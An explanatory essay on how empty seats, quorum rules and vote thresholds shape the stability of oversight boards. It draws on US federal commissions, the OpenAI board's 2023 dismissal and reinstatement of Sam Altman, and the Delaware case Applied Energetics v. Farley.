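# Designing oversight boards that stay stable when members leave

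## How an empty seat changes what a board can do

An oversight board can check or overrule the people who run an organisation. Rules that let the board keep acting after some of its members have left make it easier to capture, but rules that stop it from acting make it easier to paralyse.

Capture means that a board is controlled by the people it exists to check, or by one faction of its members. This can happen through appointments and removals, or because so many seats are empty that a few people can outvote the rest. Paralysis means that the board cannot make a valid decision because too few members take part, the vote is tied, or it falls short of the majority the rules require.

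Both dangers are much older than artificial intelligence, and town councils, courts and company boards have written rules for them. They matter for AI because some leading developers have given small boards large powers. At Anthropic, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake elects a majority of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company. On a body of five, two departures can change who wins a vote.

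Much of the evidence on quorum rules comes from American government. In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) collected the rules of seventy-six federal commissions, and they give an example of how absences can let a minority decide. Three members of a five-member commission favour one option and two favour another. The three win if everyone votes, but the two win if they both attend and only one of the three does. Requiring everyone to attend would prevent this, but any single member could then stop all business by staying away.

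### How seats empty

A board's authorised seats are all the seats it has under its rules, filled or empty, and its members in office are the people who hold seats at a given moment. The number of members can fall below the number of authorised seats with years of warning or with none.

Resignation is the hardest cause of vacancy to write rules against. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, went from five members to one in 2025 after four resigned in quick succession. The motives Bednar and Phillips give are ordinary. The former chairman apparently preferred leaving to staying on as a junior colleague, two members chose academia, and one went to a lobbying group. A death also leaves a seat empty, but with no notice period in which to look for a successor.

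A member with a conflict of interest may resign, or may only sit out the decisions the conflict affects. Sitting out, known as recusal, empties the seat for one decision at a time, but even that can hinder a board's work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, once needed three of its five members to conduct any business. It relaxed the rule in 2005 because its chair recused so often.

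The end of a term is the one departure that everyone can foresee. Many boards limit the disruption by allowing holdovers, members who stay after their terms end until a successor takes over. Fifty-eight of the seventy-six commissions have such a clause, and thirty-three of those allow the member to stay indefinitely. But a holdover clause doesn't require a member to stay. Raymond Limon, a member of the three-seat board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, retired on the last day of his term in February 2025, though the law would have let him serve for up to another year.

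Staggered terms address a different risk, that many terms end at once. Members are divided into groups whose terms end in different years. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats and six-year terms, and *The Toothless Tiger*, a paper on the agency's structure, says that two new commissioners were meant to join every two years. On that schedule, an appointer would need two rounds to replace a majority. The paper also reports that replacements have not arrived on schedule. Staggering also doesn't help when members leave mid-term.

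Finally, a member can be removed, with or without cause. Removal without cause requires no proof of misconduct. For example, the statute for the Federal Service Impasses Panel, which settles disputes between federal agencies and unions, lets the President remove any member and sets no conditions. Removal with cause requires a reason from a list. The statute for the National Labor Relations Board allows members to be removed "for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, but for no other cause". A member who can be removed only for cause can vote against the wishes of the person with the power to dismiss them and expect to keep the seat.

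US agencies have now lost much of that protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling concerns the President's power over federal agencies, so a private company or trust can still write protection against removal into its charter. Whether that protection holds depends on who can amend the charter.

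### Who fills them

On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members choose their own successors. This is quick, and no outsider can keep seats empty by declining to appoint anyone, but it gives whoever remains a great deal of power. Suppose a nine-member board divides five to four, and three of the five leave. The old minority now outnumbers the other side four to two. If four votes are enough to elect new members, it can fill the three empty seats with allies and gain lasting control, with seven of the nine seats, through an accident of timing.

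The remaining members may also prefer to leave the seat empty. Bednar and Phillips cite an 1860 California judgment, *McCracken v. City of San Francisco*, on a body that filled its own vacancies. The court reasoned that an empty seat should add nothing to the remaining members' power, so that they are "under no temptation to leave the vacancies unfilled".

Having an outsider appoint members removes that temptation, but the outsider may be tempted to leave seats empty. The President appoints all five members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, subject to the Senate's consent, and a President who dislikes what a commission does may decide not to nominate anyone to it. Some statutes therefore divide the power to appoint. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each appoint two members of the Social Security Advisory Board, so no single person can leave the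 whole board empty. Statutes can also set deadlines for appointments, but only four of the seventy-six commissions have them, and Bednar and Phillips found no meaningful way to enforce any of the four.

Shareholders fill the seats on most company boards and occasionally on those of public bodies. For example, shareholders of the National Consumer Cooperative Bank appoint twelve of its fifteen board members. Shareholder appointment is awkward for a board meant to restrain a company, because shareholders profit from the conduct the board may have to stop and could capture the board through their appointments.

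### Three ways to count a majority

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The US Supreme Court has nine seats and a quorum of six, so five justices cannot decide a case even if they all agree. A separate rule sets how many of those taking part must vote yes, usually more than half. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. For example, the Federal Reserve's seven-seat Board of Governors needs five votes for certain actions.

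A requirement for "more than half" is unclear unless the rules specify which total to use. For example, a board might have nine authorised seats, three of them empty, with five of the six members in office attending a meeting.

Suppose a nine-seat board has six or seven members in office, and five attend a meeting. If a motion needs a majority of authorised seats, all five must vote for it. If it needs a majority of members in office, four votes are enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board was down to six directors when four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. If the motion needs only a majority of those present, three members can act for the whole board. With every seat filled and everyone attending, the same three could lose by six votes to three.

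This last way of counting is common and lawful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five seats and a quorum of three, and it decides by a majority of those present, so two commissioners can exercise its full authority if only three attend. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a majority of a quorum may act for the whole body unless a statute provides otherwise. It rejected a lower court's ruling that three members of a five-member commission must agree before an order could bind.

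Company boards generally work the same way. Under the Arizona Legislature's *10-824. Quorum and voting*, a quorum is a majority of the fixed number of directors, including empty seats, and a majority of the directors present decides. Delaware law also counts empty seats. But the Arizona statute lets a company lower its quorum to one third, so a nine-seat board could pass a motion with only three directors present and two voting for it.

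A board's quorum can shrink as members leave. The Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 7-128-205*) set the default quorum for nonprofits at a majority of the directors in office just before the meeting begins. The FTC's relaxed 2005 rule is similar, counting only members in office who have not recused themselves. Under such rules, the quorum can fall to one member. *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* (2018), from the law firm Kelley Drye, discusses whether the agency could act by a vote of one to nil.

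A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it gets harder to meet as members leave. On a nine-seat board that requires five votes, a bare majority is enough when every seat is full. With six members in office, five must agree, so two dissenters can block any decision. With five members the vote must be unanimous, and with four the threshold can't be met. The table compares this with a rule that shrinks with the board, where the quorum is a majority of members in office and a majority of those present decides.

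| Members in office, of nine seats | Fixed rule (five yes votes): members needed to block | Shrinking rule: quorum | Shrinking rule: fewest votes that can carry a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | no motion can pass | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | no motion can pass | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | no motion can pass | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | no motion can pass | 1 | 1 |

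A board that needs a supermajority of its authorised seats becomes unable to act after fewer departures than one that needs a simple majority. Two thirds of nine is six votes, so the board needs unanimity with six members in office and can do nothing with five. Congress anticipated this problem at the Federal Reserve. When fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of those who remain can replace the usual five votes. This prevents paralysis, but it also means that three people can do what the law otherwise reserves for five.

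Departures can also produce ties. A board of nine cannot tie if every member votes yes or no, but a board of eight or six can. A tie over one motion may do little harm. Deadlock, a lasting tie or mutual veto, does the most damage when it extends to choosing new members, because a self-perpetuating board split three to three cannot elect a seventh member to break the tie.

Who writes the quorum rule also matters. Congress set one for forty-one of the commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, and in twenty-eight of these the required number stays the same however many seats are empty. Of the thirty-five for which Congress set no rule, nine adopted one that counts only members in office and six chose a fixed number. These numbers are small, and the researchers could find no rule for twelve commissions, but the difference is what one would expect, since board members would rather their board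 kept working. An oversight board that can set its own quorum will probably also move towards letting fewer people make decisions.

### Vetoes and approvals

Who gains from a board's paralysis depends on the kind of power the board holds. Suppose a board oversees the release of new AI models. If it holds a veto, the company can release a model unless the board votes to stop it. If the company needs the board's approval, the model stays unreleased until the board votes yes. A working board can decide the outcome under either arrangement. When the board is paralysed and cannot vote, the release goes ahead if the board has only a veto, but not if its approval is required.

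Losing a quorum can help or hurt the people and companies a board regulates, as two US agencies show. When the Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in 2025, it could no longer vote on the outcome of investigations, which helps anyone who has broken the campaign-finance rules. The Federal Communications Commission lost its quorum a few weeks later, which was expected to delay approval of large mergers and so hurt the companies that wanted to merge.

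Suppose a nine-seat board has six members in office and needs five votes for any decision. Four of the six think a new model is too dangerous to release. If the board has a veto, they are one vote short of using it, and the company releases the model. If the company needs the board's approval, the model is held back because only two members will vote for it. Now suppose four of the six think the model is safe. The release goes ahead under a veto, but under an approval requirement the four are one vote short, so two members can block a release that most sitting members support.

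If the board can veto the company's decisions, the company gains from every empty seat and has a reason to delay any appointments it can influence, so this arrangement is more exposed to paralysis. If the company needs the board's approval to act, it needs a board that can vote. It then wants seats filled quickly, preferably with people inclined to say yes, which makes the board more exposed to capture.

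The same counting rule can therefore be a safeguard in one charter and a weakness in another. Letting three of five members present decide helps a depleted board keep its veto. If releases require the board's approval, however, the same rule lets three people out of nine authorise one. A board could count votes differently for each decision, with a low threshold for stopping a model and a high one for permitting it, though three members could then hold up a release that the other six wanted.

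A deadline can remove the difference between an approval requirement and a veto. A company that must wait for approval may ask for a clause that treats the board's silence as agreement after, say, thirty days. The board can then block a proposal only by objecting in time, and without a quorum it can't object, so every proposal goes through.

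## OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023: nine directors, then six, then a vote by four

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later set up a commercial company to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had nine directors in January 2023. By 17 November three had left, and the remaining six had been unable to agree on replacements. That day, four of the six voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

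Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed against the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He lost after a three-week trial in spring 2026, as KQED reported, but several former directors testified under oath and thousands of pages of documents became public.

That evidence varies in quality. The tax filings, early bylaws and messages are documents, but accounts of the directors' motives come mostly from their own testimony, given about two years or more after the events. Some details of their quarrels come from anonymous sources in newspaper reports.

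### From nine directors to six

Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Musk and Altman were the first directors. When Musk left in February 2018 only four people remained on the board, but a fifth joined the next month and others soon followed. These nine held seats at the start of 2023:

| Director | Main occupation | What happened in 2023 |
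|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his seat on 17 November |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair | Lost his seat on 17 November |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss Altman and stayed |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left |
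| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | Left early in the year |
| Shivon Zilis | Director of operations at Neuralink | Left in March |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | Left in July |

Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (Semafor, 2023), citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman had insisted on the departure. Messages from October 2022 show that the matter was already causing tension. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Sutskever as feeling "betrayed" by Hoffman, while Altman weighed Hoffman's past help against what he saw as a careless decision.

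Zilis resigned on 23 March and gave no public reason. She worked for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and Musk was by then attacking OpenAI in public, but any link between his attacks and her resignation is a guess. Hurd resigned on 13 July to run for president and dropped out three months later. Toner testified that Altman had considered giving Hurd's campaign several hundred thousand dollars while expecting him to return to the board. Altman gave up the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

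### The empty seats

Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). A few days after Altman's dismissal, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat but could not agree. They relied on two unnamed sources, but Toner later confirmed the deadlock under oath. She accepted a lawyer's description of Altman as dragging his feet and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

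The directors disagreed about what kind of person the board needed. They considered four people known for work on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with experience of commercial start-ups. This fits Semafor's report that he had been trying to add directors, so both sides apparently wanted to fill the seats.

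D'Angelo interviewed one of Altman's candidates, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. McCauley recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself had said his long acquaintance with Altman might be a problem.

A three-to-three split would explain the deadlock, but that is an inference from where the directors worked, and they may never have held a formal vote. If Sutskever had backed one of the outsiders' candidates, that candidate would have had four votes out of six. Either he disagreed with the outsiders about the candidates, or the board wanted consensus.

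While the seats were empty, Altman pressed for more departures. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because a Quora product called Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the directors had already agreed to disqualify only people closely involved with a company training its own competing models. She thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had started to supervise the company more actively. Loeber, who was not involved, thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

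In October Toner's seat came into question. She had co-written a paper that, in Altman's view, criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised that of its competitor Anthropic. In an email that the New York Times saw, he called the paper dangerous to the company, which was under federal investigation at the time. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. She counted this among the incidents that led the board to dismiss him.

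With six directors, a majority took four votes. If Toner had left, a majority of the remaining five would have taken only three, so the three OpenAI employees on the board could have filled every empty seat by voting together. That Altman had this in mind is again an inference.

### Why four votes were enough

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, which allow between one and seven directors. The board had nine directors in 2023, so OpenAI had presumably amended at least that limit by then. If the voting rules had stayed the same, four of the six remaining directors could dismiss Altman without warning him.

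Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors oversaw the organisation and could dismiss its officers with or without cause. They were also its legal "members", a role much like that of shareholders in an ordinary company. As members, they elected and removed directors, set the number of seats, filled vacancies and amended the bylaws, which made the board self-perpetuating. The bylaws set no deadline for filling a seat, and nobody outside the board could fill one while the directors disagreed.

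The quorum for a board meeting was a majority of the directors in office, so it fell from five to four as the board shrank from nine to six. Once a quorum was present, a majority of those present could decide. Each director had one vote, and the bylaws gave the chair no second vote to break a tie.

Acting as legal members, the directors could remove any director without cause by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. They needed as many signatures as it would take to win a vote with every director present, which was four on a board of six.

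The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it had to follow stricter procedures. It had to give every director at least 48 hours' notice of a meeting. To act without a meeting, it needed written consent from every director, including Altman.

Four directors could get around this in two steps. They could first sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman as directors. The four would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

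They may have done that. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a 16 November document in which all four terminated Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. But in Loeber's timeline, the board removed Altman at one meeting on the 17th and Brockman at another a few minutes later. The 2016 rules would have required notice to Brockman of the first meeting, and Fortune (2023) reported that he said he had not known about it.

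### What nine directors would have needed

Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that the departures mattered. OpenAI's lawyer asked him what he had been waiting for before proposing Altman's removal. He answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He had been considering the removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession, though he could not remember which ones.

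If all nine directors had voted, a majority would have been five, so the four who dismissed Altman would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. How any of the three would have voted is unknown, though Sutskever's answer suggests he expected them to protect Altman. If he was right, Altman had weakened his own position by pushing Hoffman out.

The table shows how many votes a dismissal would have needed at each size of the board, if every director took part.

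| Directors in office | Simple majority | Two thirds of directors in office | Two thirds of nine seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Four votes became enough when the board fell to seven in March. Hurd's departure in July left that number unchanged but made a tie possible. A seventh director could have stopped the dismissal only by changing the mind of one of the four who voted for it. Loeber suggested that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, which is wrong on votes alone. Hoffman might have changed a director's mind, and Semafor thought he had enough stature to do so.

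Requiring a two-thirds vote of the directors in office would not have saved Altman either, since four is exactly two thirds of six. Hurd's departure would have been decisive under that rule, because a board of seven would have needed five votes.

If the rule had required two thirds of nine seats, all six directors would have had to agree, and Altman could have vetoed his own dismissal. If the rule had also covered appointments, any one of the six could have blocked every candidate, worsening the deadlock over empty seats.

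Which directors can vote also matters. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a rule that two thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Under such a rule, any two of the three non-employee directors on the November 2023 board could have dismissed Altman, and Sutskever would have had no vote. With all nine directors in office, a dismissal would have needed four of the six non-employees.

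### Five days in November

Sutskever read Altman the board's decision on a video call on Friday 17 November. The public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. At the trial, Fortune (2026) reported, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider.

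OpenAI's executives confronted the directors within hours. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. Toner replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity.

By Saturday evening, executives were negotiating for Altman's return and the board's immediate resignation. Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

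*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported on Sunday that the talks had stalled over Altman's role and the board's makeup. D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new set of directors. Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that his proposal did not work. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and announced that it stood by its decision to remove Altman.

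OpenAI's investors had no votes on the board, but the company needed their money, and it also relied on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. The offer made it much easier for staff to threaten to leave, and more than 750 of about 800 signed a letter saying they might.

The staff also had a financial stake in the outcome. While Microsoft was discussing the move, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost at least $25 billion. The directors had no comparable offer for anyone who stayed.

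Murati was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Altman and Brockman were off the board, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority without him, with three votes out of four. They had a quorum and could have kept Shear in office, but they could not make the staff stay.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Under the 2016 bylaws, only sitting directors could elect new ones, so the outgoing directors would have had to vote for their own replacements.

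The directors had made concessions, but they resisted Altman's wish for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing (Bloomberg, 2023). They also pushed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that somebody on the new board would remember what had happened. McCauley had doubts about whether Taylor could judge Altman impartially, but Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to question either new director's independence.

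### A rash decision or a lawful one?

Much of the case that a depleted board acted rashly comes from Sutskever. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo also repeated her accounts of what had happened to other people. He did not check those accounts with the people involved, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He later described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

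The four had also not secured the support they needed. They expected Murati to defend the decision that made her interim chief executive, but she was soon working to reverse it. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. On a larger board, the four would have had to persuade at least one more director, who might have asked for firmer evidence or a better plan. On this reading, the vacancies let four people act and also deprived them of colleagues who could have warned them, particularly Hoffman, who knew how investors and founders behave in such disputes.

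The other reading is that the board used its power as intended. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered his testimony, also quoted McCauley: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Outside directors depend on management for most of their information, so it is hard for them to do their job if they doubt what the chief executive tells them.

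The four directors also had reasons to act quickly and in secret. Altman had tried to move two of the three outside directors off the board within about seven months, and losing either would have cut the four votes to three. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. The four were two thirds of the directors in office and would have been a majority even on a board of seven, the most that the 2016 bylaws allowed, so they did not exploit a quirk of the quorum rules.

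In June 2023, Altman cited the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, saying, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the events of November, the philosopher Toby Ord responded, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes both remarks.

The second reading better explains why the dismissal failed. A majority of five on a nine-member board would have faced the same staff letter and the same offer from Microsoft. Quorum and supermajority rules determine whether a vote is valid, and the four directors' vote was valid. A higher threshold would have avoided the crisis only by preventing the board from dismissing Altman.

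If the directors had given clear reasons on the first day and chosen a successor willing to defend them, fewer employees might have signed the letter threatening to quit. The months of deadlock over new directors probably left the board less prepared, and its poor preparation probably strengthened its opponents.

### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement, the new board commissioned an independent review of the dismissal. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 but not the full report.

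WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They had dismissed him quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

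These findings partly support both readings. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and they used it without much preparation. The review's independence was limited because the two directors who oversaw it got their seats through the agreement that brought Altman back.

The summary's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security also appears to conflict with McCauley's later testimony. She agreed under oath that the reasons included three incidents involving OpenAI's safety reviews: two in which Altman made false statements and one in which he failed to disclose a test in India that had skipped the review. The two accounts can both be true if the directors objected to being misled rather than to the products themselves, although that is a fine distinction for a board that was supposed to oversee safety.

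On the day it published the summary, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, and D'Angelo was the only one who had voted to dismiss Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

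## Delaware law and the company with one director left

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's corporation statute governs their boards wherever their own documents don't set a rule. A company can change many of the statute's rules in its charter (formally its certificate of incorporation) or in its bylaws. A dispute at a small defence company in Arizona tested what those rules allow when a board has only one director left.

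### One director, three seats

Applied Energetics, of Tucson, developed laser and anti-mine technology for the US military. In 2006 its stock market value was nearly $1 billion. Its government funding then ran out, and its board shrank along with the business. One of six directors resigned in December 2010 and was not replaced. Two more left in July 2012, when the board cut its authorised seats to three, and another resigned in March 2015. That left George Farley, a former accounting firm partner, and a fellow director named Levy.

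The fullest account of what followed is Laster (2020), *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*. Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, ruled before any trial, so he had to give Farley the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts.

Farley wanted to revive the company, while Levy wanted to shut it down. The company contends that Levy opposed a plan to issue five million shares to each of them, which Farley disputes. Levy resigned on 10 February 2016. Farley asked at least seven people to join the board, and all declined.

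Five days after Levy left, Farley signed a "Written Consent of Board of Directors" as the board's only member, granting himself twenty million shares. He granted himself another five million as the only member of the compensation committee, which the board had suspended in 2012. He also gave himself a salary of $150,000 a year and paid a scientist, lawyers and an accountant in shares.

Farley's twenty-five million shares came to about 16% of the enlarged company. The stock was trading at roughly $0.003 a share when he issued them. By the time he left, the price was $0.076, which would have made them worth $1.9 million.

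Two law firms reviewed the paperwork, but neither asked whether one director could act for a board of three. Four shareholders sued Farley in January 2017 without raising the point. In March 2018, holders of 58% of the shares removed him and elected three new directors. The company sued him that July but did not mention the missing quorum in its first complaint. In January 2019, nearly three years after Farley signed, a judge found that he had probably lacked the authority to issue the shares.

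### Why one signature was not enough

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the default quorum is a majority of "the total number of directors". Delaware courts read this as the number of seats, including empty ones. A board with three seats needs two directors for a valid meeting, so Farley could not hold one alone.

The bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as one third of the seats, unless the charter forbids it. Applied Energetics had kept the majority rule. If its bylaws had set the quorum at one third, a single director would have been a quorum on a board of three, and the objection that defeated Farley would not have applied. The table shows how many departures would leave a board without a quorum under each rule.

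| Authorised seats | Default quorum | Departures that end it | Lowest quorum bylaws can set | Departures that end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The floor also limits rules that count only the directors in office. On a nine-seat board, such a quorum stops shrinking at three.

Because empty seats count, adding seats without filling them makes a quorum harder to reach. Laster discusses a 1946 case in which shareholders had raised the number of seats from seven to ten, but nobody had filled the new ones. Four of the seven directors later met and issued 75,000 shares. Four is a majority of seven but not of ten, so the court held the issuance invalid.

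In Delaware, directors whose terms have ended can stay on as holdovers indefinitely unless they resign or are removed.

Farley's main defence relied on section 141(f), which lets a board act without a meeting if all its members consent in writing. As the only member, he argued that his signature alone was unanimous consent. Laster answered that written consent can replace only a decision the directors could have made at a meeting, so enough of them must sign to make up a quorum. On Farley's reading, any remaining directors, however few, could take any board action by signing a consent, and the statute would not need its separate rule letting them fill vacancies. Laster also pointed to Delaware's preference for decisions that directors reach together, after hearing each other's objections.

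The unanimity requirement lets any director force a meeting. Four OpenAI directors faced this obstacle in 2023 while Altman was still on the board.

Farley's lawyers also argued that the company had changed its bylaws by conduct, either cutting the board to one seat or lowering the quorum to one third. But directors need a quorum to amend bylaws, and Farley didn't have one. The shareholders could have made the change, but Laster would not treat their inaction as consent.

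The default quorum for a committee is looser than the board's, because it is a majority of the directors then serving on the committee and can fall to one as members leave. A committee can also exercise most of the board's powers. A company that gives oversight of AI safety to a board committee therefore needs to set that committee's quorum itself, or the quorum rule that stopped Farley may not apply.

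Delaware also relaxes the quorum in emergencies such as an attack, a nuclear disaster or a pandemic. Under section 110 of the Delaware Code, company officers who are present count as directors, in order of rank, if a meeting needs them to reach a quorum. An ordinary wave of resignations would not qualify as an emergency, but in a catastrophe the executives of an AI company could end up voting as members of the board that supervises them. A board can prevent this by adopting emergency bylaws with a different rule.

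### Refilling the board and removing directors

Farley could have filled the two empty seats without anybody's permission. Section 223 of the Delaware Code lets a majority of the directors in office fill vacancies even when they are too few for a quorum, and gives a sole remaining director the same power.

Delaware law was once stricter about filling board vacancies. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc.* (1923), four directors tried to fill one of two vacancies on a nine-seat board. The court held that they could not, because they were one short of a quorum. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Section 223, Title 8, Delaware Code* later allowed directors to fill seats "though less than a quorum". Today those four directors could fill the vacancy because they would be a majority of the seven in office.

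Directors short of a quorum can fill only existing seats. Reder (2021) explains in *Chancery Court Employs Context-Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations of DGCL Provisions* that they cannot enlarge the board and then fill the new seat. Otherwise, the remaining directors could keep adding seats until their allies outnumbered everyone else.

Directors whose resignations take effect at a later date can vote on their successors. This allows an orderly handover, but it also lets a majority made up of departing directors choose who controls the board after they leave.

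The law firm Potter Anderson notes that shareholders keep their own right to fill vacancies, because section 223 provides that directors "may" fill them. If the directors in office hold less than a majority of the seats, holders of at least 10% of the voting shares can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election to fill the empty seats or replace people the remaining directors have already appointed. If no directors are left, any officer or shareholder can call a shareholders' meeting or ask the court for an election.

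Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares can also remove any director with or without cause, but on a staggered board they need cause unless the charter says otherwise. Where one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This rule matters for Anthropic's Trust-elected directors.

The section gives directors no power to remove one another. But Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* notes that after shareholders remove a director, the remaining directors can fill the seat unless the charter or bylaws prevent it. Shareholders who remove a director without electing a replacement may therefore get a successor they didn't choose.

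A court can also remove a director, but only if the director has already been convicted of a crime connected with their duties, or a court has already ruled that they were disloyal to the company. The court must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

In a deadlock, section 226 allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to keep the business going if a shareholder applies. One ground is that the directors are so divided that they cannot reach the required vote, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. This ground fits a board split three to three over a decision the company urgently needs, but it is poorly suited to a board with one director, who has nobody to disagree with. The law provides for filling empty seats by election, but winning one can take a long time. Farley's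 opponents took two years to remove him.

### Repairing an invalid act

Delaware courts used to treat shares issued in breach of the statute as void, and a later vote could not make them valid. Since April 2014, sections 204 and 205 have allowed companies and courts to repair such acts. Both options remain available, according to *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024, updated June 2026), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

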